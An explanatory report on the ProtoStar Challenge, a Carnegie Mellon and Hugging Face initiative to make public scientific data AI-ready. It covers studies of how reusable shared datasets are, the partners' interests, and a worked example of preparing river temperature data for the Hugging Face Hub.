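# The ProtoStar Challenge: preparing public scientific data for AI

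## What Carnegie Mellon and Hugging Face announced

The ProtoStar Challenge is an initiative to make public scientific data easier for researchers and artificial intelligence (AI) tools to use. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh announced on October 29, 2026 that it would host the first challenge (*CMU to Host Challenge to Put Scientific Data to Work With AI*, 2026). The university is working with Hugging Face, a company that runs an online platform for developing and sharing AI models and datasets. Its other partners are the universities in the Open Forum for AI (OFAI), an initiative on open and human-centred AI that began at Carnegie Mellon in 2024. Sayeed Choudhury, an associate dean of the university's libraries, leads OFAI.

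Carnegie Mellon's case for the challenge, in the excerpt that CMU Libraries published under the same title (2026), is that making research public is only the first step towards getting any use out of it. The data may be split across separate systems, stored in incompatible formats, or documented too poorly for other people or their software to work with. Partridge and Day (2026), in *PSDI Project Shows How Physical Sciences Data Can Be Made Ready*, describe much the same situation in Britain, where data that AI researchers could use often already exists but is scattered across formats, storage services and research groups.

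The ProtoStar Challenge, which Carnegie Mellon will host, is part of Project ProtoStar, a wider partnership of Hugging Face, universities and research bodies. The project aims to make publicly funded science "AI-ready", which means roughly that AI tools can work with the data without guesswork. Hugging Face launched the project on the same day with a post, *Announcing Project ProtoStar* (2026), whose first-named authors come from Hugging Face, Carnegie Mellon and the Open Research Community Accelerator. In a separate statement, which Targeted News Service carried, George Washington University called itself a founding partner in a national effort.

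George Washington University attributes the project to Hugging Face, and the summary CMU Libraries attached to its notice also suggests that the company is behind it. According to that summary, Hugging Face and OFAI want to help universities and their federal partners make common use of the Hugging Face platform for open science, above all for storing and working with researchers' data and AI models. This goal is more specific than tidier data, since a university could want tidier data without wanting to keep it on one company's platform.

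The project began at least four months before its launch. On June 21, 2026, the *Project Protostar* page on Hugging Face had two members and no public models. By October 29 it had six members, including Choudhury, Greg Tananbaum of the Open Research Community Accelerator and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face's policy team. Ghosh had just published a dataset there under the name "mous". In early December the challenge was five weeks old, too new to judge by results. The problem it addresses is easier to examine, because several teams have recently measured how much public research data people outside the original research team can use.

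### What makes a dataset usable

A dataset is a collection of related observations, such as a table of river temperatures or ten thousand microscope images. Metadata is information about those observations, such as the quantity measured, the units, the instrument and the time. For example, a table might have a column headed "T" with ten river readings, nine of 14 and one of −999. A hydrologist will guess that T is a temperature in degrees Celsius and that −999 means the sensor failed. Without a note explaining this, a program will average the column and return −87.3. The remedy is a data dictionary, a guide to what the columns and rows contain. According to *A sharing practices review of the visual search and eye movements literature*, this is the most valuable metadata that can accompany a shared dataset, and without it other researchers can only make educated guesses.

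Where the data is stored also matters. A repository stores datasets and gives each one a lasting address. Many researchers instead attach their data to a journal article as a supplementary file, which journals encourage. According to *Datagraphy*, a paper on how researchers find datasets, these files often have no permanent identifier, so links to them can stop working.

The usual standard for good practice here is FAIR, a set of principles from 2016 under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Findable data has a permanent identifier and a description that a search engine can index. Accessible data can be obtained through a known procedure, which may include a login or an application, so FAIR data need not be open to everyone. Interoperable data uses formats and vocabularies that other systems share. Reusable data comes with a licence and an account of its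 origin.

A dataset can meet all of this and still be unsuitable for training an AI model. *Automated Data Readiness for Scientific AI* (Wilkinson, Anantharaj and colleagues, 2026) defines AI-ready data as machine-readable datasets that have been cleaned and checked in a way that suits the field, with the raw measurements turned into quantities a model can learn from. The metadata must also be full enough for others to repeat the training and testing of a model. The team works at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and has found in its work that FAIR data may still need heavy conversion before a model can use it. For example, two climate datasets can both have excellent metadata but use different grids or scales. A model trained on both will learn from the mismatched data, and its builders will get no warning.

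Weigel, Bumberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science*, divide readiness into 25 criteria. These cover how the data was prepared, its quality, its documentation, access to it, and its "targets", meaning the right answers from which many models learn (the label "cat" on a picture of a cat). Many of the criteria overlap with FAIR, and the additions are mostly about disclosing defects. A provider should state how many values are missing and what was done about them, which biases are likely, how uncertain the measurements are, and which decisions a person made by hand.

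Weigel and colleagues deliberately did not make "high quality" itself one of the 25 criteria, because they hold that readiness depends on the use. A scientist whose forecasting method cannot handle gaps in the data wants them filled, while one building a model to fill gaps needs them left open and clearly marked. An older checklist for Earth science data includes whether the provider has filled all the gaps, but filling them would ruin the dataset for the second scientist. They consider it futile to prepare data for every possible use, because nobody knows the uses in advance.

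The framework has a narrow base. Its criteria came from regular expert meetings around one German data infrastructure, and the survey of machine learning users that informed them drew only ten usable answers. Other fields will need other criteria. *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data*, whose list guides a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, also covers ethics, regulation and whether anyone will maintain the data. But the argument about purpose seems right, and it is a problem for any effort that promises AI-ready science in general. Organisers can name a use and prepare the data for it, or they can document the data well enough for later users to decide for themselves. These two approaches require different work and different measures of success.

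### How much shared data other people can reuse

Proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, has a strong record of sharing data. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers made 40,826 datasets public through ProteomeXchange, a consortium of repositories. In *How Reusable Are Public Proteomics Datasets in Practice?*, Leite, Carregari and colleagues (2026) selected 500 human-sample datasets dating from late August to early December 2025. They checked what an outsider could do with each one using only what the repository held.

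They first looked for a description of the experiment's design, such as which samples came from patients and which from healthy people. Then they looked for a finished table of protein quantities. Without one, a user has only partial results or raw instrument files, and raw files take expertise, computing power and time to process. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Leite and colleagues report.

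| How the deposit identifies the groups | Datasets | Of these, with finished quantities |
|---|---|---|
| A file links each sample to its group | 135 | 103 |
| Only the names of samples, files or columns hint at it | 195 | 86 |
| No reliable information | 170 | 56 |

Leite and colleagues counted a dataset as directly reusable if it had the finished quantities and a reader could work out the groups, even from names alone. Of the 500 datasets, 189 (37.8%) met this standard. A person can understand a name like "control_3", but such names are a poor basis for software that has to process thousands of deposits, so the team also applied a stricter test. It required the finished quantities, an explicit file linking samples to groups, and some further context such as age, sex or laboratory batch. Only 64 datasets (12.8%) passed. The 56 datasets in the bottom row have finished quantities, but outsiders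 can't reliably tell which numbers belong to which group.

These percentages may make the datasets look slightly worse than they are. Only one reviewer classified all the datasets, although a second reviewer checked 122 of them and agreed on 98.4%. The test suits experiments that compare groups and undercounts other kinds, whose results do not fit such a table. Leite and colleagues also deliberately ignored the journal articles, which might contain the missing details.

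*A decade‐scale audit of microbiome AI‐readiness* (Degregori, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has figures on how often the article would help in another field, the study of the microbes that live in and on the human body. It examined 1,222 studies that gave a reference number for data in a public repository. Of these, 403 also supplied details of individual samples with the article, and in only 272 did the sample names in those details match the names in the repository. So the article could fill the gap for about 22% of the studies, and even then somebody has to fetch the file and join the two by hand.

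Their main audit covers 2,896 human microbiome studies from 2012 to 2025. They checked whether the repository recorded the disease status, age and sex of the person behind every sample, and found that it did for 170 studies (5.9%). Another 360 gave at least the disease status, even if only through the sample's name, and 539 shared DNA sequences with none of these facts attached. The remaining 1,827 studies (63.1%) shared no sequence data that another team could reuse, including 88 that cited a reference number that led to nothing usable.

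Degregori and colleagues conclude that 85.5% of some 720,000 samples cannot be used in large comparisons unless somebody writes to the studies' authors. This figure is less certain than it looks, because they had to estimate the size of 1,827 studies from the average of the others. Without those studies, about 268,000 samples remain, all with sequences that anyone can download. About 61% of these still lack the disease status, which makes them nearly useless for a medical question.

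Over the fourteen years the audit covers, the odds that a study lacked a reference number fell by nearly 4% a year. Researchers got better at depositing sequences, but not measurably better at describing the samples. Similarly, studies in prestigious journals were more likely to have usable sequences but no more likely to have the disease status attached. Degregori and colleagues credit the wealth of public DNA data largely to journals and funders that made deposit compulsory. Researchers seem to supply little beyond what somebody checks, and although repositories require some fields, the facts that matter most to a biologist usually go into optional ones.

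Other counts differ, partly because each team sets its own test. *The systematic assessment of completeness of public metadata accompanying omics studies* (2025) covers 253 studies. On average, researchers had shared 74.8% of the important traits of their samples in either the article or the repository, but the repositories alone held only 62%. Only 11.5% of the studies shared all of these traits. In experimental psychology, Towse and colleagues found earlier that 68% of the datasets they checked were not reusable, mostly because they lacked raw data or metadata. It would be a mistake to average these figures or use them to rank the fields, but poor description appears in all of these assessments, including those where the files are easy to download.

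Proteomics, at least, already has an agreed file format for linking samples to data, so a lack of standards isn't to blame there either. Leite and colleagues ask for wider use of that format, not a new one. They suspect that timing is part of the problem. Researchers tend to write their metadata as a chore when they submit. Some analysis programs can now produce it during the analysis, which spares researchers much of the work.

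### Whether AI tools can do the cleaning themselves

Preparing data takes most of the effort in many AI projects. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a share of 70% to 80%, but that figure comes from a 2017 paper, written before coding agents could help. These agents now write, run and debug the programs that clean a dataset, so one might reasonably ask why anyone still needs to organise people to do this work.

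Agents without guidance make mistakes that are hard to spot. Wilkinson and colleagues describe one that can occur when researchers hold back part of a dataset to test a model. Researchers commonly rescale the numbers by their average and spread before training. If an agent calculates the average over the whole dataset, including the test portion, information about the test leaks into the training, and the model may score better than it should. Agents may also assume what a scientific file format means without checking, and leave no record of what they did. The Oak Ridge team's remedy is REDI, a free software framework with ready-made cleaning steps that agents can use instead of inventing their own. In trials on data from climate science, protein research, materials science and nuclear fusion, REDI turned every raw dataset into one that matched what specialists had prepared.

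Software that can gather and convert data will keep getting better, which should help with two of the three obstacles on Carnegie Mellon's list, scattered files and incompatible formats, because the information already exists. Missing documentation is harder to fix. An AI agent can search the article for a patient's age or write to the researchers, and Degregori and colleagues recommend using AI to help repair old records. But an agent cannot work out which of forty unlabelled samples came from sick people if nobody recorded it anywhere the agent can reach. For 170 of the 500 proteomics datasets, the repository gave no reliable way to tell. If the ProtoStar Challenge works mainly on data that is already public, it will probably make more progress with scattered and incompatible files than with undocumented ones, unless it can bring back the people who made the data to describe it.

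## The organisers and their case for shared scientific data

Carnegie Mellon is helping to launch the challenge through OFAI, which began as an AI policy project. The university started OFAI in 2024 with money from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, and the NobleReach Foundation, which encourages talented people to work in public service. Carnegie Mellon also contributed its own funds, which came from the library's reserves, according to Choudhury (2024) in *Open Forum for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI)*. The other founding universities were George Washington University, the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Texas at Austin. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, joined at the start, as did a technology programme of the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

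Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Launches New Initiative for Human-Centered AI* describes the initiative's main planned product as an "Openness in AI" framework, which would break the vague idea of open AI into parts that people can discuss separately. The university also promised position papers, policy recommendations, prototypes, original research and a way of training young people for public service jobs in AI, all for 2024, but the list did not include preparing research data.

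The most visible change since then has been the growth of the network. In March, Trinity College Dublin announced that it would contribute to OFAI's research group, including work on tools that help organisations explain automated decisions (*Trinity partners with Open Forum for AI*, 2026). OpenMined, which builds software for using private data without exposing it, joined a data working group that was not among the original five. That group drafts policies for responsible data use, which brings OFAI closer to the subject of ProtoStar. The openness framework seems to have moved more slowly. In a February lecture, *The Imperative of Openness in AI*, Choudhury (2026) presented it as a rigorous definition of openness and its value that has to take account of each particular use. A set of repaired datasets would be more concrete and easier for outsiders to judge.

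### Choudhury's argument about infrastructure

Choudhury's case for OFAI starts from a comparison with the internet, which industry, universities and government built together. Purdue Libraries' *Building a more open future for AI* (May 2026) summarises a talk in which he argued that AI is also infrastructure, but that the roles of these three groups are out of balance. Companies invest heavily and move fast, and without a public and academic counterweight AI may develop too narrowly. According to Carnegie Mellon University, this might happen if people come to believe that AI always needs enormous amounts of data and computing power and is too complex to examine. Large technology companies may then end up regulating themselves by default.

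Klosowski (2026) reports in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* that companies produced more than 90% of the notable models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked for 2025. Better public data may not correct this imbalance, because anyone can use a public dataset, including the companies with the most computers. A university that cleans up its data and publishes it may help the firms that are already ahead.

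The argument works only if shared data gives universities something besides the data. It might give them influence over which problems people work on. Klosowski points out that universities and hospitals know which questions matter in a laboratory or on a ward, and can test whether a model works outside the place where it was built. Good data might also make smaller models sufficient. Choudhury told his Purdue audience that small, specialised models can be just as effective as huge ones, especially in combination. If this is true in a given field, a university could do a lot there with a well-prepared dataset and modest computers. Otherwise, publishing the data will do little for the university's own position, though science may still benefit.

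### Four barriers to AI in science

Channing and Ghosh (2025), who both work for Hugging Face, make a fuller argument for organising scientists around shared data. In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, they argue that AI's contribution to science depends less on building more autonomous models than on how scientists share work, credit and resources. Both are members of ProtoStar's project page on Hugging Face. The company has also built a science community on the paper's argument, which Hugging Face's *Hugging Science* cites as the basis of its vision. So the paper is probably the best available guide to the thinking behind the challenge, although it came out first. The paper names four barriers.

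**Community dysfunction.** Channing and Ghosh complain that when AI companies promote "AI scientists", they hide the people who collected the data, ran the experiments and maintained the software. Universities make this worse by hiring and promoting people for new models and giving little credit for datasets, even though a good dataset may stay useful for decades. Scientists and machine learning researchers also want different things. A biologist wants to know which interactions hold a protein in shape, while a machine learning researcher may be content with the best score on a test. In one example, a model predicted the paths of planets accurately but had not learned Newton's law of gravity, so its predictions did not explain why the planets move as they do.

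They propose training people in both fields and writing software that hides the technical details from each side. Their model is a fellowship programme, funded by Schmidt Sciences, that supports about 160 postdoctoral researchers a year at nine universities and gives each one mentors in both science and AI. They report that early outcomes are better than those of ad hoc partnerships, but give no figures. They support their claims about this barrier mostly with examples and plausible reasoning about incentives.

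Many fields run into the same computational problems. For instance, the equations that describe moving fluids are used in weather forecasting, fusion research and aircraft design, so a better general way of solving them would help all three. But grants and career incentives favour narrower work within one discipline. Channing and Ghosh want funders to back work on the common problems and researchers to organise around shared tests with agreed scores. Their main precedent is CASP, a long-running test of protein structure prediction.

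They also recommend prize competitions. By their count, the DREAM Challenges in biomedicine and the Vesuvius Challenge, a contest to read charred Roman scrolls, have drawn more than 30,000 participants across sixty competitions and led to over 105 publications. DrivenData, which runs contests on social problems, has received 245,000 submissions and paid out more than $4.8 million in prizes. These figures show that contests attract people, but not how often anyone used the winning methods afterwards or whether ordinary grants would have achieved as much.

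Data fragmentation is the barrier closest to what Carnegie Mellon says the ProtoStar Challenge will address. The paper's best evidence for it is a 2019 cancer imaging project in which researchers tried to harmonise nine files from a public archive. They spent 329.5 hours over six months, or nearly 37 hours per file, and found only 41 fields shared by three or more files. Channing and Ghosh add that each new project has to repeat such work, which shuts out smaller institutions with nobody to do it.

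Physicists have similar trouble. TREASURE, a US project to convert particle collider data for AI, grew out of a proposal that calls incompatible formats the main barrier to AI-driven discovery in the field. Applicants have good reason to present the problem they want to solve as the main one, but the experiments do generate exabytes of data, and one exabyte is a billion gigabytes.

Channing and Ghosh recommend simple formats that many people will use over more elaborate ones. Bioinformatics researchers learned this with MAGE-ML, a flexible standard that proved too complex for easy data exchange, so they moved to a spreadsheet version called MAGE-TAB. The paper's larger success story is the Materials Project, a free database of the computed properties of more than 154,000 materials. It has over 600,000 registered users, and its staff have worked hard on documentation and on recording where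 each number came from.

The Materials Project is an imperfect precedent for ProtoStar. Its staff could choose a format before computing the data, but ProtoStar's partners want to use data that many teams have already produced in their own ways. A simple format is also not enough by itself, since proteomics researchers have already agreed on one and most of their datasets don't use it. The proteomics example supports the wider argument about incentives more than it supports the call for new standards.

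Scientists have unequal access to computing power. In a survey that Channing and Ghosh cite, 66% of scientists rated their satisfaction with their computing resources three out of five or lower, and only 10% had state-of-the-art hardware. The gap between countries is much larger. About 5% of African AI researchers have the computing power they need for complex tasks, and African researchers may wait six days for a cycle of work that takes 30 minutes in the richest countries.

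The organisers propose shared infrastructure that its users own, with steady funding for maintenance and publicity. Publicity matters because free computing and storage often go unused when researchers have never heard of them. The organisers also acknowledge that somebody has to curate the datasets, answer questions and moderate discussions, which universities rarely reward. Hugging Face's own science community grew quickly through volunteer effort, and they admit that nobody knows how long that will last.

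### Whether organisation is really the tightest limit

A sceptic could accept that all four barriers exist but argue that other problems matter more. Scientists may have too little data, too little computing power or models that are not good enough. If so, better cooperation won't achieve much until someone fixes those problems.

Data is scarce partly because researchers don't cooperate enough. Channing and Ghosh give the example of a cancer study with 10,000 genes but only 100 patients, which is far too few for most models to learn from reliably. If ten hospitals have run such studies and recorded them in compatible ways, a researcher can pool 1,000 patients. Preparing existing public data can help with this pooling, but if the disease is rare and doctors have only examined 150 people with it, the only solution is to wait or to measure more people. DeBenedictis, Andrew and Kelly (2025),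 in *Kickstarting Collaborative, AI-Ready Datasets in the Life Sciences with Government-funded Projects*, want the US government to pay for new collections of large, high-quality datasets, and they also say that researchers lack incentives to collaborate on them.

The paper's argument is harder to make for computing power. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who leads the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission to use AI in science, stressed the need for more data and computing power when he spoke at Brookhaven National Laboratory in February 2026. Channing and Ghosh treat the lack of computers as a social problem too, because institutions decide who gets them. But by that definition nearly every shortage is social, since somebody could always have decided to pay for more. This makes the claim in the paper's title very hard to refute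 and therefore less informative.

A more useful question is whether a funder's next million dollars would do the most good spent on coordination, computers or new measurements. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but it does suggest that future researchers compare successful and failed attempts to set up data standards and shared tests, which would be a start.

The third version of the reply, about model ability, has become much stronger since the paper appeared. In 2025 Channing and Ghosh wrote that AI systems were good at optimising within a well-defined problem but could not work out which problems were worth studying. Models have improved greatly since, and the paper's dismissal of the "AI scientist" as a myth now looks like its weakest part. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* recommends language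 and reasoning models as the best foundation for scientific models. Language and reasoning models can also lower some of the four barriers. They can explain a biologist's question to a programmer, and an AI agent could now do much of the matching of fields across nine cancer files, though someone would still need to check that two fields with the same name mean the same thing.

Better models may even make careful data more valuable. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how University of Washington students tried AutoDiscovery, its tool for finding patterns worth investigating. According to Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery*, the tool can find promising leads, but this makes human judgment, expertise and validation more important. One student exercise reported by the tool's maker is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sensible.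 If software can propose a hundred hypotheses in an afternoon, scientists will spend more of their time checking them, and they will need data with clearly explained columns to do so.

People who put other constraints first still ask for organisation. The Foundation for American Innovation wants a national consortium for scientific data alongside its language models. In Stanford HAI's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025), scholars at Stanford University call for government support of a "team science" model. So a modest version of Channing and Ghosh's thesis holds up. Poor organisation is a real limit, and a few universities and a hosting company can do something about it without building a data centre. The stronger version, that poor organisation is often the primary limit, remains unproven, and how much it limits research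 probably varies a good deal from field to field.

### Hugging Face's advice against one-off contests

In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy asked the public how to train scientists and engineers in AI, with answers due by March 4, according to its *Genesis Mission RFI Analysis* (2026). The response from Hugging Face (2026), which Ghosh signed with the company's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, also urged the department to make open, reusable outputs a condition of funding. Every project would have to publish its datasets, documented code and tests, with exceptions for security and intellectual property, and the department would score grants partly on whether other groups reused them.

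The response supports this with Hugging Face's own analysis of more than 850,000 AI models, which found that disclosure of training data fell from nearly 80% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Hugging Face blames incentives, but the analysis doesn't establish the cause. Judging by the microbiome audit, requiring datasets would probably get them submitted, but the department would have to employ people to read the documentation if it wanted that to be good too.

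Hugging Face's most relevant advice for the ProtoStar Challenge is about evaluation, or testing whether a method works. It asked for "sustained funding rather than one-off contests" and recommended recurring series of challenges, such as CASP and the DREAM Challenges, in which contestants submit answers without seeing the solutions, software scores the answers, and everyone meets afterwards to discuss the results.

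A current DREAM contest shows how much preparation even one round needs. Teams must predict where a given protein sits in a human cell by generating a microscope image of it. Baker (2026) explains in *The CM4AI-AnVIL DREAM Challenge data is ready to analyze on CWIC* that the training images come to almost 700 gigabytes, so an online workspace stores them next to the computers that process them, and nobody has to download anything. The organisers supply the scoring code and keep a set of images hidden for the final test. Baker's team added a tutorial and a workflow that takes newcomers as far as a first score. Much of this work would be useful again in a second round, but a contest that ends after one round uses it only once.

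The ProtoStar Challenge does not clearly contradict Hugging Face's advice to the government. CMU Libraries called the challenge "inaugural", which suggests that the organisers intend to hold more. Repetition also matters less for a contest to prepare data than for one to test methods. A test becomes more valuable when it is repeated because people can compare results from year to year, but a repaired dataset is useful as soon as it is published, even if the contest never happens again.

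But datasets also need maintenance. Users find errors, file formats change, and some questions can only be answered by the people who did the work. If those people were contestants who left when the challenge ended, the dataset will slowly get worse. Scoring is also harder than in CASP, where predictions can be compared with a right answer. One test could be to give a prepared dataset and a scientific question to a team that has never seen the data, and see whether they can answer correctly without contacting the original researchers. That takes longer than checking that every metadata field is filled in, but it measures what the organisers care about. By Hugging Face's own standard, the first challenge should be followed by a budget for the second and a named person responsible for each dataset.

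### What each partner stands to gain

Hugging Face sells subscriptions, storage and the computing power to run models. It also hosts public data and models for free, which helps its business because every useful dataset gives researchers another reason to visit the platform. A laboratory that already keeps its data there will find it convenient to pay for other services there. Channing and Ghosh report that the platform has more than 2 million models, 500,000 datasets and 11 million users. Publicly funded research would add material that is expensive to produce, and the company would not have to pay for it.

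The company also stands to gain from government. In its response to the Department of Energy, Hugging Face presented its platform as a working example of shared scientific infrastructure and suggested that department programmes connect with an evaluation coalition it hosts. It also advised the department to treat the distribution of models and data as "infrastructure procurement", for which Hugging Face would be an obvious bidder. Hugging Face's published list of policy papers includes four submissions on American science policy between June 2025 and March 2026.

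None of this makes the advice wrong, and Channing and Ghosh declare their employment in the paper. They say they dealt with the conflict by also covering academic and government services, and by recommending practices instead of platforms. But they are inconsistent about ownership. They write that lasting infrastructure depends on community ownership "rather than a reliance on commercial platforms", and shortly afterwards present the Hugging Face Hub, the company's platform, as a case study in community-owned infrastructure. Its users contribute most of what makes it valuable, including some of the code that reads scientific file formats, but they don't own it, so they cannot set its prices or stop its owners from selling it.

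The universities get free storage, a large audience for their data and tools that many of their researchers already know. A data challenge also lets OFAI show practical results after two years spent largely on policy and partnerships. Its leadership has ties to its backers. By the launch in 2024, Choudhury had become a senior adviser to the Omidyar Network, one of OFAI's funders, and sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative, one of its partners. Carnegie Mellon University disclosed both roles at the time, and there is nothing improper in them, but because of them, agreement among these organisations about the value of openness should not count as several independent opinions.

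Choudhury's choice of a corporate partner is somewhat at odds with his worry about corporate power. The most likely explanation is that Hugging Face makes money when many different people publish models and data, so it shares OFAI's interest in openness. Their interests could differ over where the data is hosted. Smith (2026), in *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don’t Need AI Lock-In*, warns that a university that buys AI tools may be unable to leave the vendor without dismantling everything it has built around them. A public dataset is easier to move than a campus-wide AI assistant because anyone with permission can copy the files, but the links other people have made to it, its version history and its users' habits are harder to transfer.

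Klosowski recommends that institutions sharing computing power have an agreement that states what each partner gets in return. For ProtoStar, such an agreement would need to cover who pays for storage if the free terms change, and whether each university keeps a full copy of its data elsewhere.

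## How a dataset is made ready for AI on Hugging Face

Preparing a dataset for the Hugging Face Hub is mostly clerical work, and most of it comes before the upload. In this invented example, a university has recorded water temperatures at 12 stations along a river and wants to publish the readings so that others can train models to predict water temperature. The readings are in 40 spreadsheets that several people kept in different ways. The software, formats and rules in the example are real.

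### From 40 spreadsheets to one table

The university should first find out whether it may publish the readings. A water company may own two of the stations and have lent its data for a single project, or some spreadsheets may contain the phone numbers of volunteers who read the thermometers. Kapitsaki (2026), in *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, analysed 11,682 datasets on the Hub and found that some listed personal or other sensitive data among their fields.

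This check is best done early, because some mistakes on the Hub are hard to undo. The Hub keeps a history of changes, so phone numbers deleted from the current version of a dataset can remain in an earlier one. A DOI (digital object identifier), the kind of permanent identifier that journals give their articles, makes mistakes even harder to undo. According to Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)*, the owner of a dataset with a DOI can't delete, rename or hide it without applying to the company's support staff. In a thread on the company's forum called *Is there a way to delete/hide a published Dataset with assigned DOI?*, one user asked for help because their team had published a dataset containing somebody else's data and the DOI stopped them from taking it down.

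Once the rights are clear, someone has to combine the 40 files into one table, with a row for each reading and columns for the station, the time and the temperature. Hugging Face lists CSV, a plain-text format for tables, among its natively supported file types, but not Excel spreadsheets. If the university uploaded its 40 spreadsheets unchanged, users could download them but would have to combine them themselves. It also helps to add a column with the name of the original file, so that users can trace a reading they doubt. Spreadsheets that several people kept will probably overlap, and a month that appears in two of them will count twice unless someone removes the duplicates.

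Inconsistent names cause similar trouble. One person wrote "Mill Bridge", another "Mill Br." and a third "MB3" for the same station, and a program will treat these as three stations. Giving each station one identifier and keeping a list of the old names fixes this.

The next step is to make the units consistent. Eleven stations report a river temperature of 15 °C on the same afternoon, and the twelfth reports 59 because it used Fahrenheit. The conversion, (59 − 32) × 5/9, gives exactly 15, so all twelve agree. Without it, their average is 18.7. This error is easy to notice because 59 °C is implausible for a river. But a depth of 6 could be in feet or metres, so somebody has to find the person who recorded it and ask.

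Missing readings can do more damage, and a stray −999 is harder to notice in a larger table. With 99 readings of 15 °C and one −999, the mean is (99 × 15 − 999) / 100 = 4.86 °C. The mean of −87.3 °C in the earlier table of ten readings was plainly impossible, but 4.86 °C is a plausible winter river temperature.

The university should replace the code with an empty cell, which brings the mean of the remaining readings back to 15 °C, and record why the reading is missing in another column. The reason matters because sensors may fail mostly when the river freezes, which would make the remaining readings too warm on average. Cleaning can't fix that, but users who know about it can allow for it. If the university also fills the gaps with estimates, it should mark them as estimates.

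### Choosing a file format

A CSV file stores a table row by row. It might list the station, time, temperature and depth of the first reading, then those of the second, and so on. To average the temperatures, a program has to read all the other values too. Parquet, the format that Hugging Face recommends, stores the table column by column, so a program can read only the temperatures. In a table with 50 columns of similar size, that means reading about a fiftieth of the data. Values in the same column also tend to be similar, which makes them easier to compress.

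Parquet files also record the type of data in each column, and Hugging Face's *File formats* gives this as the reason for preferring them. A CSV file is only text, so the program that opens it has to infer the types. It may turn station "007" into the number 7, or read 03/04/2021 as 3 April when the author meant 4 March.

The choice between CSV and Parquet makes little difference for the river data. Twelve stations with hourly readings produce 105,120 rows a year, which any laptop can handle as a CSV file. Parquet's efficiency matters for tables thousands of times larger. Converting to Parquet also doesn't correct bad values, so a −999 left in the table will still be there afterward.

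The university could leave this step to the Hub. According to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*, the Hub automatically converts the first 5 gigabytes of every public dataset to Parquet and displays the table on the dataset's page. The owner of a larger dataset should upload it in Parquet, because in other formats the Hub shows only the first 5 gigabytes.

Above each column, the Hub shows a small graph of how the values are distributed and the share that are missing. If the university had left −999 in the table, the graph would have one bar at the far left and all the real temperatures bunched together on the right. That would probably hide the Fahrenheit station until someone removed the −999 values. The Hub would also report that no temperatures were missing, because it would treat −999 as an ordinary number. An attentive person has a good chance of catching such mistakes on this page, but the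 Hub won't correct them.

### Describing the data for people and for software

Each dataset on the Hub can have a dataset card, a text file that appears on the dataset's main page. A short block at the top holds the licence, language and search tags in a fixed format, and the rest is free text. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*, the Hub can automatically detect types of data such as audio or geographic data, and it lists software that can open the files. People have to write nearly everything else, including a description of any likely biases in the data.

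A good card for the river data would name the sensors, give their depth, identify the station that used Fahrenheit and list the reasons for missing readings. It would also mention that someone moved the Mill Bridge sensor into the shade in 2016, because otherwise a model may learn that the river suddenly cooled. A card with only the description "Water temperatures from 12 stations" would be accurate but nearly useless.

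Software can't rely on free text, so a dataset can also have a description in Croissant, a metadata format from MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared standards and tests for machine learning. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) divides the description into four layers. The first holds general facts such as the name, creator and licence. The second lists the files, and the third sets out the columns and where the values in each one come from. The fourth records what the data means, for example that two columns of numbers are a latitude and a longitude. The description is separate from the data, so nobody has to change the data to add it.

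With such a description, machine learning software can load datasets from different platforms in the same way, and Google's dataset search can find them. Akhtar and colleagues also tested whether people could write the descriptions. The results were good, but the nine volunteers came from Croissant's own development community.

Croissant descriptions covered more than 400,000 datasets in 2024. By February 2026 they covered 700,000, according to MLCommons (2026). Much of this growth is due to automation, because the Hub generates Croissant metadata from a dataset's files without any work by the owner. But Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) point out in *CroissantMiner* that platforms can only infer a dataset's structure this way. The Hub can detect that the river table has a column of decimal numbers called "temp", but it can't infer that the sensors hung half a metre below the surface.

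Croissant has optional fields for such context, including how people collected the data, what is missing and what the data should be used for. Version 1.1, from January 2026, also lets publishers record where each file came from and what users may do with it. The university could attach a machine-readable tag that limits the water company's readings to non-commercial use, and software could check the tag before using the readings to train a model.

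These fields can be hard to fill in. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made them compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026. Arda and colleagues cite a survey after the 2025 conference in which 16% of authors in its dataset track reported trouble with their submissions, mainly with hosting the data and producing Croissant metadata. Hydrologists will probably need help, since even some machine learning researchers struggle with this.

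### Dividing the data for training and testing

Splitting the river readings into training and test data at random would give a misleading score. Random splits are the usual method, perhaps with 80% of the readings for training and 20% for testing.

Suppose one station sits below a cold spring and always reads about 8 °C, while the others read about 15 °C. A random split puts most of the cold station's readings in the training data, so the model learns that this station is cold and predicts its test readings almost perfectly. Hourly readings make the test even easier, because the training data usually include the temperatures an hour before and after the one being predicted. This doesn't help at a thirteenth station below another cold spring, where the model may well predict 15 °C and be wrong by seven degrees.

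To find out whether a model can make predictions for new stations, the university should divide the data by station, for example with nine for training and three for testing. A model that has only memorised its training stations will then do badly on the test. Because three stations make a small test, a careful researcher would train the model twelve times, leaving out a different station each time, and average the errors. If the table still lists one station under two names, "Mill Bridge" and "MB3", that station may end up in both the training data and the test.

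Dividing the data by station is wrong for other purposes. A water manager who wants next year's temperatures at the same 12 stations should train a model on the earlier years and test it on the latest one. So the university has to decide what the test is for and explain that in the dataset card.

The Hub leaves people to decide which files are for training and which are for testing. The owner states the division in a few lines at the top of the card, and Croissant can record it for other software. Neither the Hub nor Croissant checks whether the division makes sense. A public test file can't serve as held-out data in a contest, because contestants could download the answers.

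### Versions and a permanent identifier

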